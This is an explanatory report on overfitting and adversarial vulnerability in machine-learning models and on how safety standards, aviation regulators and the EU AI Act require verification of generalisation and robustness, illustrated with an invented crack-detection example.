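# Overfitting and Adversarial Vulnerability: What Verification Must Test For in Learned Models

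## What are overfitting and adversarial vulnerability, and what does verification ask of a learned model?

Overfitting and adversarial vulnerability are two failures of machine-learning models. An overfitted model fits chance patterns in the data its developers used to build or select it, so its measured performance overstates how well it does on new data. An adversarially vulnerable model gives the right answer for an ordinary input but a wrong one for a nearly identical input that someone has deliberately altered. Both failures can occur in a program that runs exactly as its programmers wrote it, which makes them hard to catch for engineers who must check that a system does what it should before it goes into use.

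### Written rules and learned ones

A factory inspects metal castings for weight and cracks. For weight, it rejects any casting under 4 kilograms. An engineer writes that rule as a line of code, a colleague can read it, and a tester can see that it needs probing at 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01 kilograms. For cracks, the factory has only a camera, and nobody can write down, in terms of pixel brightness, what a crack looks like in every light and at every angle. So the developers collect several thousand photographs, ask inspectors to label each one "sound" or "cracked", and use an optimisation procedure to find a function that reproduces the labels. The result is a learned model, a function whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, from a handful to many billions) come from a procedure run on data rather than from a programmer. The labelled photographs are its training data.

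Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameter values and adjusts them in small steps. In each step, the procedure computes the model's outputs for a batch of photographs and compares them with the labels using a loss, a number that is small when output and label agree and large when they don't. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. The procedure then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats with another batch. The developers choose the general form of the function, the data and the loss, but not the individual parameter values, and in a large neural network they usually cannot work out a rule from those values afterwards.

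ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions that India reissued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), makes the same distinction. When engineers set the parameters by hand, the parameters reflect what they know about the application, and reviewers can assess that knowledge by established methods. Parameters that a learning algorithm derives from data are in some cases too complex for anyone to understand, analyse or verify. The report also states, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." The model will probably learn what is in the data, though not always perfectly.

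A model that worked only on its training photographs would be useless to the factory, since the inspectors have already labelled those. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes the same point about ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures that many developers use to train image classifiers. The resulting models are useful only if they also work on pictures from outside the collection.

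### Three averages and the gaps between them

Both failures have exact definitions, and these need only a little notation. Let x stand for an input, y for its correct label, θ for all the parameters together, f(x; θ) for the model's output and ℓ for the loss. The training data consist of n pairs, (x₁, y₁) up to (xₙ, yₙ), and they come from some source D: this camera, say, on this production line, with this year's castings. The first quantity is the average loss on the training sample:

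T(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Σᵢ adds up the losses of all n pairs. Training reduces T(θ), which anyone with the data can compute exactly.

The second quantity is the expected loss on new data from the same source:

G(θ) = E[ ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) ], for a fresh pair (x, y) from D

E stands for the expectation, which is the average over every pair the source could produce, with each pair weighted by how often the source produces it. Nobody has all those pairs, so nobody can compute G(θ). Developers estimate it with a held-out test set, which is labelled data they keep out of training and tuning and use only to measure the finished model.

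The difference G(θ) − T(θ) is the generalisation gap. (The similar term "generalisation error" often means G itself, as it does in *Machine Learning Testing*, a 2019 survey of 144 papers, written by Zhang, Harman and colleagues.) If the developers had fixed θ before collecting the sample, T would be an unbiased estimate of G, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. But training selects θ because it makes T small on this sample, and part of the reduction may come from coincidences, such as a speck of dust on the lens during the week when most of the cracked castings were photographed. In the extreme case, a lookup table stores every training photograph with its label and reaches a training error of zero, but gives no basis for labelling any other photograph. A milder version occurs when developers train fifty models and keep the one that scores best on some spare data. That score is partly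 due to luck, so it too overstates performance on new data.

The third quantity is the expected worst-case loss:

W(θ) = E[ max ℓ( f(x′; θ), y ) over all x′ in P(x) ], for a fresh pair (x, y) from D

Here P(x) is the perturbation set, the altered versions of x that a test or proof allows. For photographs, a common choice is to let every pixel change by at most a fixed amount ε, so P(x) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j }. With an ε of 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, most people would take the altered picture for the original. For each photograph, the maximum selects the permitted version on which the model does worst. The label y stays the same, so whoever chooses P(x) is making a judgement, which the formula does not check, that no permitted alteration turns a picture of a cracked casting into a picture of a sound one.

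A model is adversarially vulnerable when W(θ) is much larger than G(θ). W(θ) is never less than G(θ), because P(x) includes the unaltered x. If P(x) contains only x, the two are equal, and adding perturbations to P(x) can only raise W(θ) or leave it unchanged. A value for W(θ) therefore means little unless the reader knows which perturbations P(x) includes.

Losses become the percentages in test reports when ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. T, G and W are then error rates, 1 − G is the model's accuracy on new data, and 1 − W is its robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set. Testers cannot check every alteration, even for a small picture. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, and if each may stay as it is or move one brightness level up or down, the picture has 3⁷⁸⁴ permitted versions,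 roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros. Attacks search for a version that the model gets wrong, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists, so attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Two invented models

The figures in this example are invented. The factory is choosing between two models for its crack detector, and the developers have measured both.

| | Model A | Model B |
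|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training data | 99.8% | 93% |
| Accuracy on new data | 91% | 92% |
| Generalisation gap | 8.8 points | 1 point |
| Accuracy on new data when each input may be altered slightly | not measured | 40% |
| Loss of accuracy from alteration | unknown | 52 points |

A typical accuracy report contains the first two rows. They show that A overfits, with an error rate of 0.2% on its training photographs and 9% on new ones. B appears sound by comparison because the gap is narrow and its error rate on new photographs is lower, at 8%. A buyer who saw only these numbers would reasonably choose B.

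Yet for 5,200 of the 9,200 photographs that B labels correctly, some permitted alteration changes the answer to a wrong one. Testing another 100,000 photographs from the production line would estimate the 92% accuracy more precisely, but it would not reveal that B stays correct under every permitted alteration for only 40% of photographs. The alterations that cause errors almost never occur by chance in the camera's images, so testers have to search for them deliberately.

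We can't conclude that A is safer than B, because A's robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 91%. A single model can both overfit and be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. A can still be useful, since it does almost as well as B on new castings, and its overfitting harms the factory mainly if somebody relies on the 99.8% figure.

How much B's weakness matters depends on whether anyone can alter the photographs and would gain from doing so. A supplier whose payment depends on accepted castings might well try. The TR 5469 text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted recommends this kind of analysis before choosing countermeasures, and says protection may sometimes be unnecessary if the only possible victims of an attack are the possible attackers. Assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can change make up a threat model, which should determine the perturbation set.

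### Failures that are easily confused with these two

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone whose controller, trained by trial and error, beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions beat it easily. The change replaced the source D with another source, so even an accurate estimate of G for the old one no longer applied. A held-out test set can help distinguish shift from overfitting. If a model does badly in use but still does well on held-out data from the original source, shift is the more likely explanation.

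In data poisoning, an attacker adds false or manipulated examples to the training data, which damages the model's parameters before it answers its first real query. An adversarial example changes the model's input, not its parameters.

A coding error in the training program makes the computer minimise something other than what the developers intended. For example, a script might pair each photograph with the label from the wrong row of a spreadsheet. Developers can fix this by correcting the script and training again. But a model can overfit, or fail when its input is changed slightly, even when the code is correct and runs without error. Zhang and colleagues use the word "bug" more broadly, for any imperfection in the data, the learning program or the underlying software library that makes a system behave differently from what its users require. By that definition, an overfitted model that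 misses its required accuracy has a bug even if every line of code is correct.

### Verification, validation and a word with two meanings

Engineers check systems through verification and validation. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows the definitions in ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. Verification checks that a system meets the requirements its developers were building to. Validation checks that the finished product meets the requirements of its intended use. In NIST's examples, a software supplier wants confirmation that an AI system meets the client's specifications (verification), and an organisation checks whether the system it is buying meets its business needs (validation). Validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, which a developer may not have.

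Machine-learning practitioners and safety engineers mean different things by "validation". A note in clause 9.1 of TR 5469 explains that in machine learning the word refers to a step within training, when developers check whether the model has converged and they can stop, and that this is "quite different" from what safety engineers mean. The survey by Zhang and colleagues uses both senses within a few lines. It defines validation data as the data used to tune a learning algorithm's settings, and test data as the data used "to validate machine learning model behaviour".

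The US Food and Drug Administration ran into the same problem with medical devices. According to *FDA issues draft guidance*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, the agency noted that developers often use "validation" to mean data curation or model tuning, while the agency uses it to mean confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that for a hardware device, this may involve controlled mechanical, chemical or biocompatibility tests, which are very different from adjusting a model on spare data. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and the first request for comment in NIST's draft evaluation method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), is about how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

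The ambiguity matters for overfitting. Suppose a supplier reports 97% accuracy "on the validation set". If the supplier tuned the model on that set, the figure overstates performance on new data for the same reason that a training score does. A reader used to the engineering sense of "validation" would take the figure as evidence that the system is fit for its purpose.

Verification also needs a requirement to check against, and for a learned model that is the harder part. In the weight check, the requirement and the code are nearly the same. For the crack detector, as TR 5469 observes in clause 9.2.1, the choice of training data and loss function takes the place of a formal specification, so a tester has no separate statements to trace a particular behaviour to. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an ISO/IEC draft technical specification on this kind of analysis, accordingly claims in its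 introduction only that "some" AI systems can be verified against specifications.

The factory could set requirements for the averages. Its contract could require at least 90% accuracy on new photographs from this camera and this line, which the supplier must demonstrate on a held-out set with 95% confidence, and at least 85% robust accuracy when every pixel may change by up to 8 brightness levels. With 10,000 held-out photographs, both A and B would meet the first requirement. B would fail the second if its 40% refers to the same alterations, and A would still need to be tested.

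These are questions for verification. Others are left for validation, such as whether next year's castings will resemble this year's, whether 8 levels is a fair estimate of what a dishonest supplier could manage, and whether the two percentages measure what the factory cares about. The last is easy to get wrong. If one casting in twenty-five is cracked, a function that labels every photograph "sound" has an accuracy of 96%. It has no generalisation gap apart from chance variation between samples, and its robust accuracy is also 96% because no alteration can change its output. It would satisfy both clauses of the contract and score higher than A and B, but it would let every cracked casting through.

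## Why do safety standards and regulators name these two risks?

The castings factory wrote its own requirements, and a function that accepts every casting could still satisfy them. Companies that build aircraft systems, cars and industrial controls have less freedom, because standards bodies and regulators tell them which risks to examine and what evidence to produce. Traditional rules for these products assume that engineers write down what the software must do and that reviewers can trace each piece of code to those requirements. For learned models, committees have had to decide what should replace this tracing. Several have settled on requiring the same two kinds of evidence, that the model works on data from outside its training set and that small changes to an input do not cause it to fail.

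### Weaknesses that other systems do not have

TR 5469 covers functional safety in every industry. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor and a computer that stop a press when a hand comes near. Clause 8.5.3 of the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that AI models, especially complex ones such as neural networks, can have "specific weaknesses not found in other types of systems". Its main example is the adversarial attack, in which attackers use an optimisation procedure to find a way to alter the model's input. They can hide the alteration in numeric data as well as in pictures.

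The clause gives practical reasons to take adversarial attacks seriously. Adversarial examples that work on one model often work on others with a different architecture. Many products use well-known architectures or ready-trained models from public collections, so an attacker can test attacks on a copy. The attacker also doesn't need access to the computer. Researchers have shown physical attacks on models whose internals they could not see, and have changed a model's output by putting stickers on objects.

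According to the clause, a hardware fault or noise already present in the input may shift the output noticeably without any attacker, which would give engineers a reason to care even if nobody wants to attack their product. But the same clause describes the types of model open to adversarial attack as generally robust against noise, so random disturbances will seldom have the same effect as an attack.

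Before choosing countermeasures, developers should evaluate how an attack would affect functional safety in the complete system, including the camera and any processing between the camera and the model. In the factory, a supplier who can touch only the casting must find a mark that still fools the model after the lamp, lens and image compression change how it looks. The clause describes several defences, such as adding adversarial examples to the training data or filtering suspected perturbations out of the input. It adds that two published filters, MagNet and Defense-GAN, have failed in some scenarios.

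### Four criteria for test data

Overfitting appears in clause 9.3.3, which connects test data to a hazard and risk analysis. In such an analysis, engineers list the ways in which a system could cause harm and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The clause sets four criteria for the data:

- a) Every safety-relevant scenario in the analysis has corresponding data.
- b) For each risk, the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
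- c) For each of those situations, the test data are large and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system completely.
- d) For each of those situations, the results stay stable under the variations to be expected among inputs that a person would put in the same group, scenario or use case.

Suppose the castings go into car brakes, and the hazard is that the model accepts a cracked one. The engineers think it might miss a crack in shadow or under a film of oil. To meet criterion a, the developers tag each photograph with attributes such as "shadow" and "oil" and check that both scenarios occur in the data. For criterion b, they look for gaps within each scenario, such as oily castings photographed only in the light of the morning shift. The clause suggests combinatorial testing, an established software technique in which testers make sure that combinations of attributes,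 such as oil with evening light, occur in the tests. If a combination is missing, developers can collect more photographs, simulate them, or remove real ones to rebalance the set.

No one can fully meet criterion c if it is read literally. Even one small picture has too many permitted versions to check, and according to clause 9.3.6, developers cannot prepare expected answers for all outcomes. The more modest practical advice is that developers should base the amount of test data on the risk reduction required by the hazard analysis, the amount of data needed for training, and the complexity of the conditions of use.

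Overfitting and adversarial vulnerability both fall under criterion d. To detect overfitting, the clause recommends keeping training and test data independent. Developers can enforce this through procedures, software tools, or a separate testing team or organisation. They can also use cross-validation, which means training several models on different subsets of the data and testing each on the part left out.

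For robustness, the clause suggests regularisation (training methods that discourage needlessly complicated functions), randomised training, and measuring a "safe radius", the distance around an input within which the model's answer stays the same. It calls this kind of measurement "an emerging discipline". It also recommends smaller models, saying that large ones are excessively sensitive, but cites no source for this. Testers can then generate adversarial examples to find inputs that make the model fail. They can also use metamorphic testing, in which they change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer. For instance, rotating a casting by ten degrees should not change the model's answer from "sound" to "cracked".

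The averages from the previous section show why one criterion can cover both failures. A person would put two photographs of sound castings in the same group even if only one was in the training data. If a model is right about training photographs and wrong about new ones, its results are unstable within the group, and the average size of this instability is the generalisation gap, G − T. A photograph and its slightly altered copy also belong to the same group, and W − G measures the instability between them as the extra loss from the worst permitted alteration.

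The two need different evidence, though, because the small generalisation gap of the factory's model B did not indicate how much accuracy it loses when its inputs are altered. Criterion d is also open to interpretation because it covers only "expected" variations. Dust and changing light are expected on a production line, but a pattern computed by a dishonest supplier arguably isn't. The recommended techniques still include adversarial example generation, so developers have to decide how thoroughly to search for these examples.

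All of this is guidance. The clause presents its techniques as one possible set for cases in which every test input has a clear and correct expected output. It sets no pass mark for overfitting or adversarial vulnerability.

### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) turned similar concerns into numbered objectives in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* (March 2024). The paper is for companies seeking approval of machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. It relies on learning assurance, which extends the usual software development checks to the training process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes EASA's definition, which requires the company to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements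 at a specified level of performance and "provides sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

Objective LM-04 requires quantifiable bounds on generalisation, which are stated limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data. Objective LM-14 then requires the company to verify those limits on the test data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, the evidence typically combines theoretical analysis with extensive tests on difficult data.

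The National Academies point out that statistical guarantees can bound a model's loss on new data, but only under assumptions that do not hold in practice. A common assumption is that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Such a bound gives little assurance about an airport, season or camera that the data did not include. EASA itself expected a research project called MLEAP to refine the methods for LM-14.

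EASA separates the stability of the learning algorithm (Objective LM-11) from the stability of the trained model (Objective LM-12). For LM-11, the company analyses how replacing some training examples, adding noise or labelling errors, or starting from different random parameter values affects the resulting model. This is relevant to overfitting because a model that changes markedly when a few examples change probably depends on the peculiarities of those examples. For LM-12, the company checks how ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, affect the output across the whole operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work.

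Objective LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions, and its test cases include snow, fog and inputs from outside the model's intended range. EASA adds "adversarial" test cases, which it describes as cases that do not derive from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour. This definition covers more than computed changes to a few pixels. EASA suggests using an optimisation tool that searches, as an adversary would, for inputs that defeat the model. Developers can then add those inputs to the training data and retrain the model. EASA also considers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, promising for this objective, but notes that current ones appear limited to local evaluations.

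These objectives may leave a gap in adversarial testing. After training, engineers convert the model into a version that can run on the aircraft's computer, and objective IMP-10 requires them to verify that version's robustness too. The suggested test cases for IMP-10 include edge cases and inputs from outside the intended range, but not adversarial cases. Objective IMP-06 requires the company to check that conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties, but this closes the gap only if those properties include resistance to adversarial inputs.

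The aviation industry is also writing its own standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change afterwards. It also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation grades components by design assurance level, with A for those whose failure could be catastrophic, and the draft covers only level C and below. EASA likewise will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. Both restrictions apply while evidence that learned models are reliable is still limited.

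The FAA has proceeded case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function in which a pilot always makes the decision. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and how it was trained, along with the results of testing it against its requirements.

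### Road vehicles and general testing standards

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts much of the general framework in TR 5469 for cars. It divides the risks of AI systems between extensions of two existing standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctioning behaviour and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. A memory fault that corrupts a model's parameters is a malfunction. A pedestrian detector has a functional insufficiency if it runs exactly as built but misses people with umbrellas because its training data contained none. Under this division, overfitting is a functional insufficiency because no part of the model has broken.

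ISO's document gives no detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk because, according to its introduction, AI applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Instead, it sets out principles for an assurance argument, a structured case that a particular AI element in a particular vehicle is safe. A carmaker therefore has to choose and defend its own limits for the generalisation gap and robust accuracy.

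ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), or TS 42119-2, is not specific to one industry. It applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and uses a system's risks to decide which test techniques are suitable, so a risk that nobody lists may go untested. Part 3 of *Testing of AI*, which is a draft, names the adversarial risk directly. It states that AI systems can "display instability in case of slight deviations in input data", gives adversarial examples as the illustration, and concludes that continuous testing is important.

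### Law, proposals and guidance

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that imposes general legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools and safety components of some regulated products, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires technical measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion").

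The Act mentions overfitting in Article 3, not in Article 15. Article 3 uses "validation" in its machine-learning sense, defining validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning it "in order, inter alia, to prevent underfitting or overfitting". The Act therefore treats overfitting as something developers guard against during tuning, and attaches no separate duty to it. Article 15 creates a duty indirectly, because it requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. A provider who declared model A's 99.8% from the factory example would mislead buyers.

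These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 15 affects aviation indirectly, through EASA's rules. In November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this generic framework to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework classifies systems by their level of authority and adjusts the assurance requirements to each system's effect on safety. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA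 (2026) lists questions that a regulator might ask an applicant, including how the applicant verified the model's generalisation and robustness.

| Document | Force | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| NPA 2025-07 (EASA) | Proposed specifications | Published on 10 November 2025 |
| Concept Paper (EASA) | Guidance | Issue 02 from March 2024; proposed Issue 03 from 3 June 2026 |
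| ED-324/ARP6983 (EUROCAE) | Industry standard | Draft; publication target 31 December 2026, previously June 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO) | Voluntary specification | Published in December 2024 |
| TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC) | Voluntary specification | Published in November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 (ISO/IEC) | Voluntary specification | Draft; returned to committee in October 2025 |
| TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards) | Guidance | Published in 2024 |

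Another series, TS 22440, covers the same subject as TR 5469. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain application examples. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

Guidance can still take effect in a particular project. The EASA paper states that it is not definitive guidance, but EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how a specific product can gain approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done this for the first applications. The objectives on generalisation and robustness therefore already matter to those companies, whatever happens to the proposed rules.

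### Why established safety practice does not fit

A National Academies committee gives the most detailed explanation of why these bodies need new kinds of evidence, starting with error rates. An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on the ImageNet picture collection, while established safety standards and validation techniques allow engineers to build critical subsystems with failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee believes that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close this gap.

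The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of pictures and the other is normally a rate per hour of operation, and a vehicle can combine many pictures before it acts. Even so, a short calculation shows how far accuracy testing falls short. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no error on n independent test inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ for small p. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need this chance to be no more than 0.05, which requires about 3/p inputs with no errors. For a rate of 5%, that is about 60 photographs. For 10⁻⁹, it is about 3 billion, which would take 95 years to label at one photograph per second without a break.

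More fundamentally, the National Academies object that the training data, which take the place of a written specification, will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. For example, a casting whose photograph falls between photographs of two sound castings should also count as sound.

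Both failures break this assumption. An overfitted model has fitted the quirks of individual examples, so its answers between them are unreliable. An adversarially vulnerable model may answer correctly at most points between the examples but give a different answer a very short distance from any of those points. The committee says that some machine-learning algorithms have inherent difficulty meeting the assumption.

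A low average error rate can also hide failures on rare cases, which in safety work are often the dangerous ones. Training tends to lower the overall error rate by improving performance on common cases while worsening it on rare ones. The committee concludes in Finding 3-8 that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical work, partly because the statistics behind them give rare events too little weight. It wants developers to set data requirements and accuracy targets separately for each scenario, and a verification team to collect its own data.

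The National Academies committee found that mathematical proofs of robustness cover only highly restricted classes of attack and do not scale to large neural networks, so verification has to rely on tests. These tests should estimate error rates, check coverage of the operating conditions, and look for spurious correlations and adversarial vulnerability. On RobustBench, a public benchmark of adversarial robustness, the best robust accuracy had not risen much above 70%. The committee's report reflects knowledge at the end of 2024, so that figure may be out of date.

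### A safety matter or a security matter?

These documents share a line of reasoning. A model learns from a sample, but its users need it to work on inputs outside that sample, and reviewers cannot tell from its parameters whether it will. Average accuracy on held-out data is only partial evidence, and only for inputs like those in the test. The issuing bodies disagree, however, about who should deal with deliberately altered inputs.

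The AI Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. In Article 15, the paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the next paragraph covers adversarial examples and data poisoning. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025 edition) also treats adversarial examples as a security problem. It calls their use an evasion attack and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Overfitting has no category of its own in such a classification because it can occur without an attacker.

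Safety guidance differs in how it handles adversarial attacks. The National Academies want the catalogue of scenarios that guides a system's design to include these attacks, and want verification teams to test every learned component against them. EASA includes adversarial test cases in its robustness objective but also has a separate section on information security. The draft aviation standard leaves information security out of its first issue, and EUROCAE lists a separate draft report on it.

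TR 5469 takes a middle position. According to its notes to clause 8.5.1, it aims to preserve functional safety even when an AI-specific security threat is present, but does not cover how to control the malicious act itself. The notes also warn that the properties that protect a model from attack can contradict those that functional safety requires. For example, a landing aid that withholds its output whenever it detects possible tampering would be hard to deceive, but losing that output seconds before touchdown could itself be a hazard.

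*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), which sorts failures into intentional and unintentional ones, had already shown how hard the boundary is to draw. It classes perturbation attacks as intentional and "natural adversarial examples", inputs that a model gets wrong although nobody has altered them, as unintentional. The same weakness in a model can therefore produce failures of both kinds.

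The choice affects how much testing a model gets. Safety analysis usually weighs a harm by how often it will occur, and the alterations that defeat model B almost never occur by chance, so a safety team could reasonably give them little weight. A security team might concentrate on keeping intruders out of the factory's network, but a supplier can put a sticker on a casting without touching the network. Unless the factory assigns that case to one of the two teams, neither has a reason to test it.

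## How is overfitting tested for, and what can the test miss?

Overfitting can occur without an attacker, so the factory does not have to decide whether its safety team or its security team should look for it. Developers usually test for it by comparing the model's error rate on its training data with its error rate on a held-out test set, because neither a model's size nor its training record reliably shows whether it has overfitted. The test is simple but easy to get wrong, and a model can pass a properly run test and still be unfit for its job.

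### Why size and training error are poor evidence

Suppose an engineer measures the oven temperature and the shrinkage of ten castings, and the true relationship is a straight line plus measurement error. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and will pass close to the points without touching most of them. A polynomial of degree nine has ten adjustable numbers, so it can pass through every point exactly. It then reproduces the measurement errors and may swing far above and below the true line between the points. In the classical account, this is overfitting, and it happens because the function has too much capacity, or freedom to bend, for the amount of data.

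Statisticians make the account precise by imagining that the engineer repeats the exercise with many fresh samples of ten castings. The average squared error of the prediction for a new casting at temperature x then has three parts:

average squared error at x = noise + (f̄(x) − f(x))² + average of (f̂(x) − f̄(x))²

Here f(x) is the true value, f̂(x) is the prediction from one sample, and f̄(x) is the average prediction over all the samples. The middle term is the squared bias, which is large when the function is too inflexible to match the true values. The last term is the variance, which is large when predictions depend heavily on which castings are in the sample. EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024), a set of slides on the MLEAP research project, roughly equates bias with underfitting and variance with overfitting. Extra parameters lower the bias and raise the variance, so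 on this account the error on new data first falls and then rises, and a model that fits its training data perfectly is past the point where that error is lowest.

A large neural network can score perfectly on its training data whether or not it does well on new data. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, but it scored about 10% on new pictures, no better than guessing. When they trained the same network on the correct labels, with all the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, it again reached 100% on the training pictures but scored about 86% on new ones.

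The two networks have the same number of parameters and the same training error, but their generalisation gaps are 14 and 90 points. The experiment also undermines any theory that predicts the gap from architecture alone. Because this architecture can produce a 90-point gap, any such theory must allow for a gap that large even when the actual gap is small.

In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) reported a further departure from the classical curve. They trained increasingly large models on pictures of handwritten digits. As model size increased, the error on new pictures fell, then rose to a sharp peak at the size where the model could only just fit all its training data. Beyond that size the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent.

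Linear regression gives an idea of the cause. Let γ be the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2022), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out how much of the error on new data comes from fitting noise. For large problems with uncorrelated inputs, it is:

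- σ² · γ / (1 − γ) when γ is below 1
- σ² / (γ − 1) when γ is above 1

With σ² = 1, this error is 1 when there are half as many parameters as examples (γ = 0.5), 9 at γ = 0.9, 10 at γ = 1.1, 1 at γ = 2, and 0.11 at γ = 10. Near γ = 1, hardly more than one function fits all the data, and it has to bend sharply to match every noisy label. With many more parameters, many functions fit, and the fitting procedure picks the one with the smallest parameter values, which tends to be smooth. In this simple model the bias grows as γ rises above 1, so a very large model does not always beat the best small one.

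A parameter count or a training error of zero therefore cannot establish that a model has overfitted. For some tasks, an exact fit is the aim. In *MLEAP*, the summary of the same project, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks are meant to reproduce a set of lookup tables completely. In the factory, model A's 99.8% on training photographs suggested overfitting only when compared with its 91% on new ones.

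Developers usually make this comparison throughout training by plotting the loss on the training data and on held-out data after each pass. They often stop if the held-out loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. Stopping then matters particularly in adversarial training. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) complicates this rule by showing that the error on new data can rise and then fall again as training continues, most clearly when some labels are wrong.

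### How much a held-out test can establish

Suppose the factory tests model B on n held-out photographs, drawn independently from its production line. Let E be B's true error rate and Ê its error rate on the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the two can differ by t or more:

probability that |Ê − E| ≥ t is at most 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 for 95% confidence gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 photographs, t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same for a straight line and for a network with billions of parameters.

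If the developers compare k models on the same photographs, each model has its own chance of a misleading score, so the chance that at least one score is misleading can be up to k times as large. The margin becomes t = √(ln(40k) / 2n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 photographs, it is still only about 2.3 points, but the calculation requires the developers to have fixed all the models before they saw any scores.

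Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. When errors are rarer, a calculation based on the binomial distribution gives a narrower margin:

| Independent test photographs | One model (Hoeffding) | 1,000 models (Hoeffding) | One model near 92% accuracy (binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±7.3 points | ±1.7 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±2.3 points | ±0.5 points |
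| 100,000 | ±0.4 points | ±0.7 points | ±0.2 points |

The method used to calculate the lower limit on accuracy can decide whether a model passes. The factory's contract required 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. Model A scored 91%. With 10,000 photographs, its lower limit is about 90.4% by the binomial calculation but 89.6% by Hoeffding's. A contract should therefore name the method as well as the confidence level.

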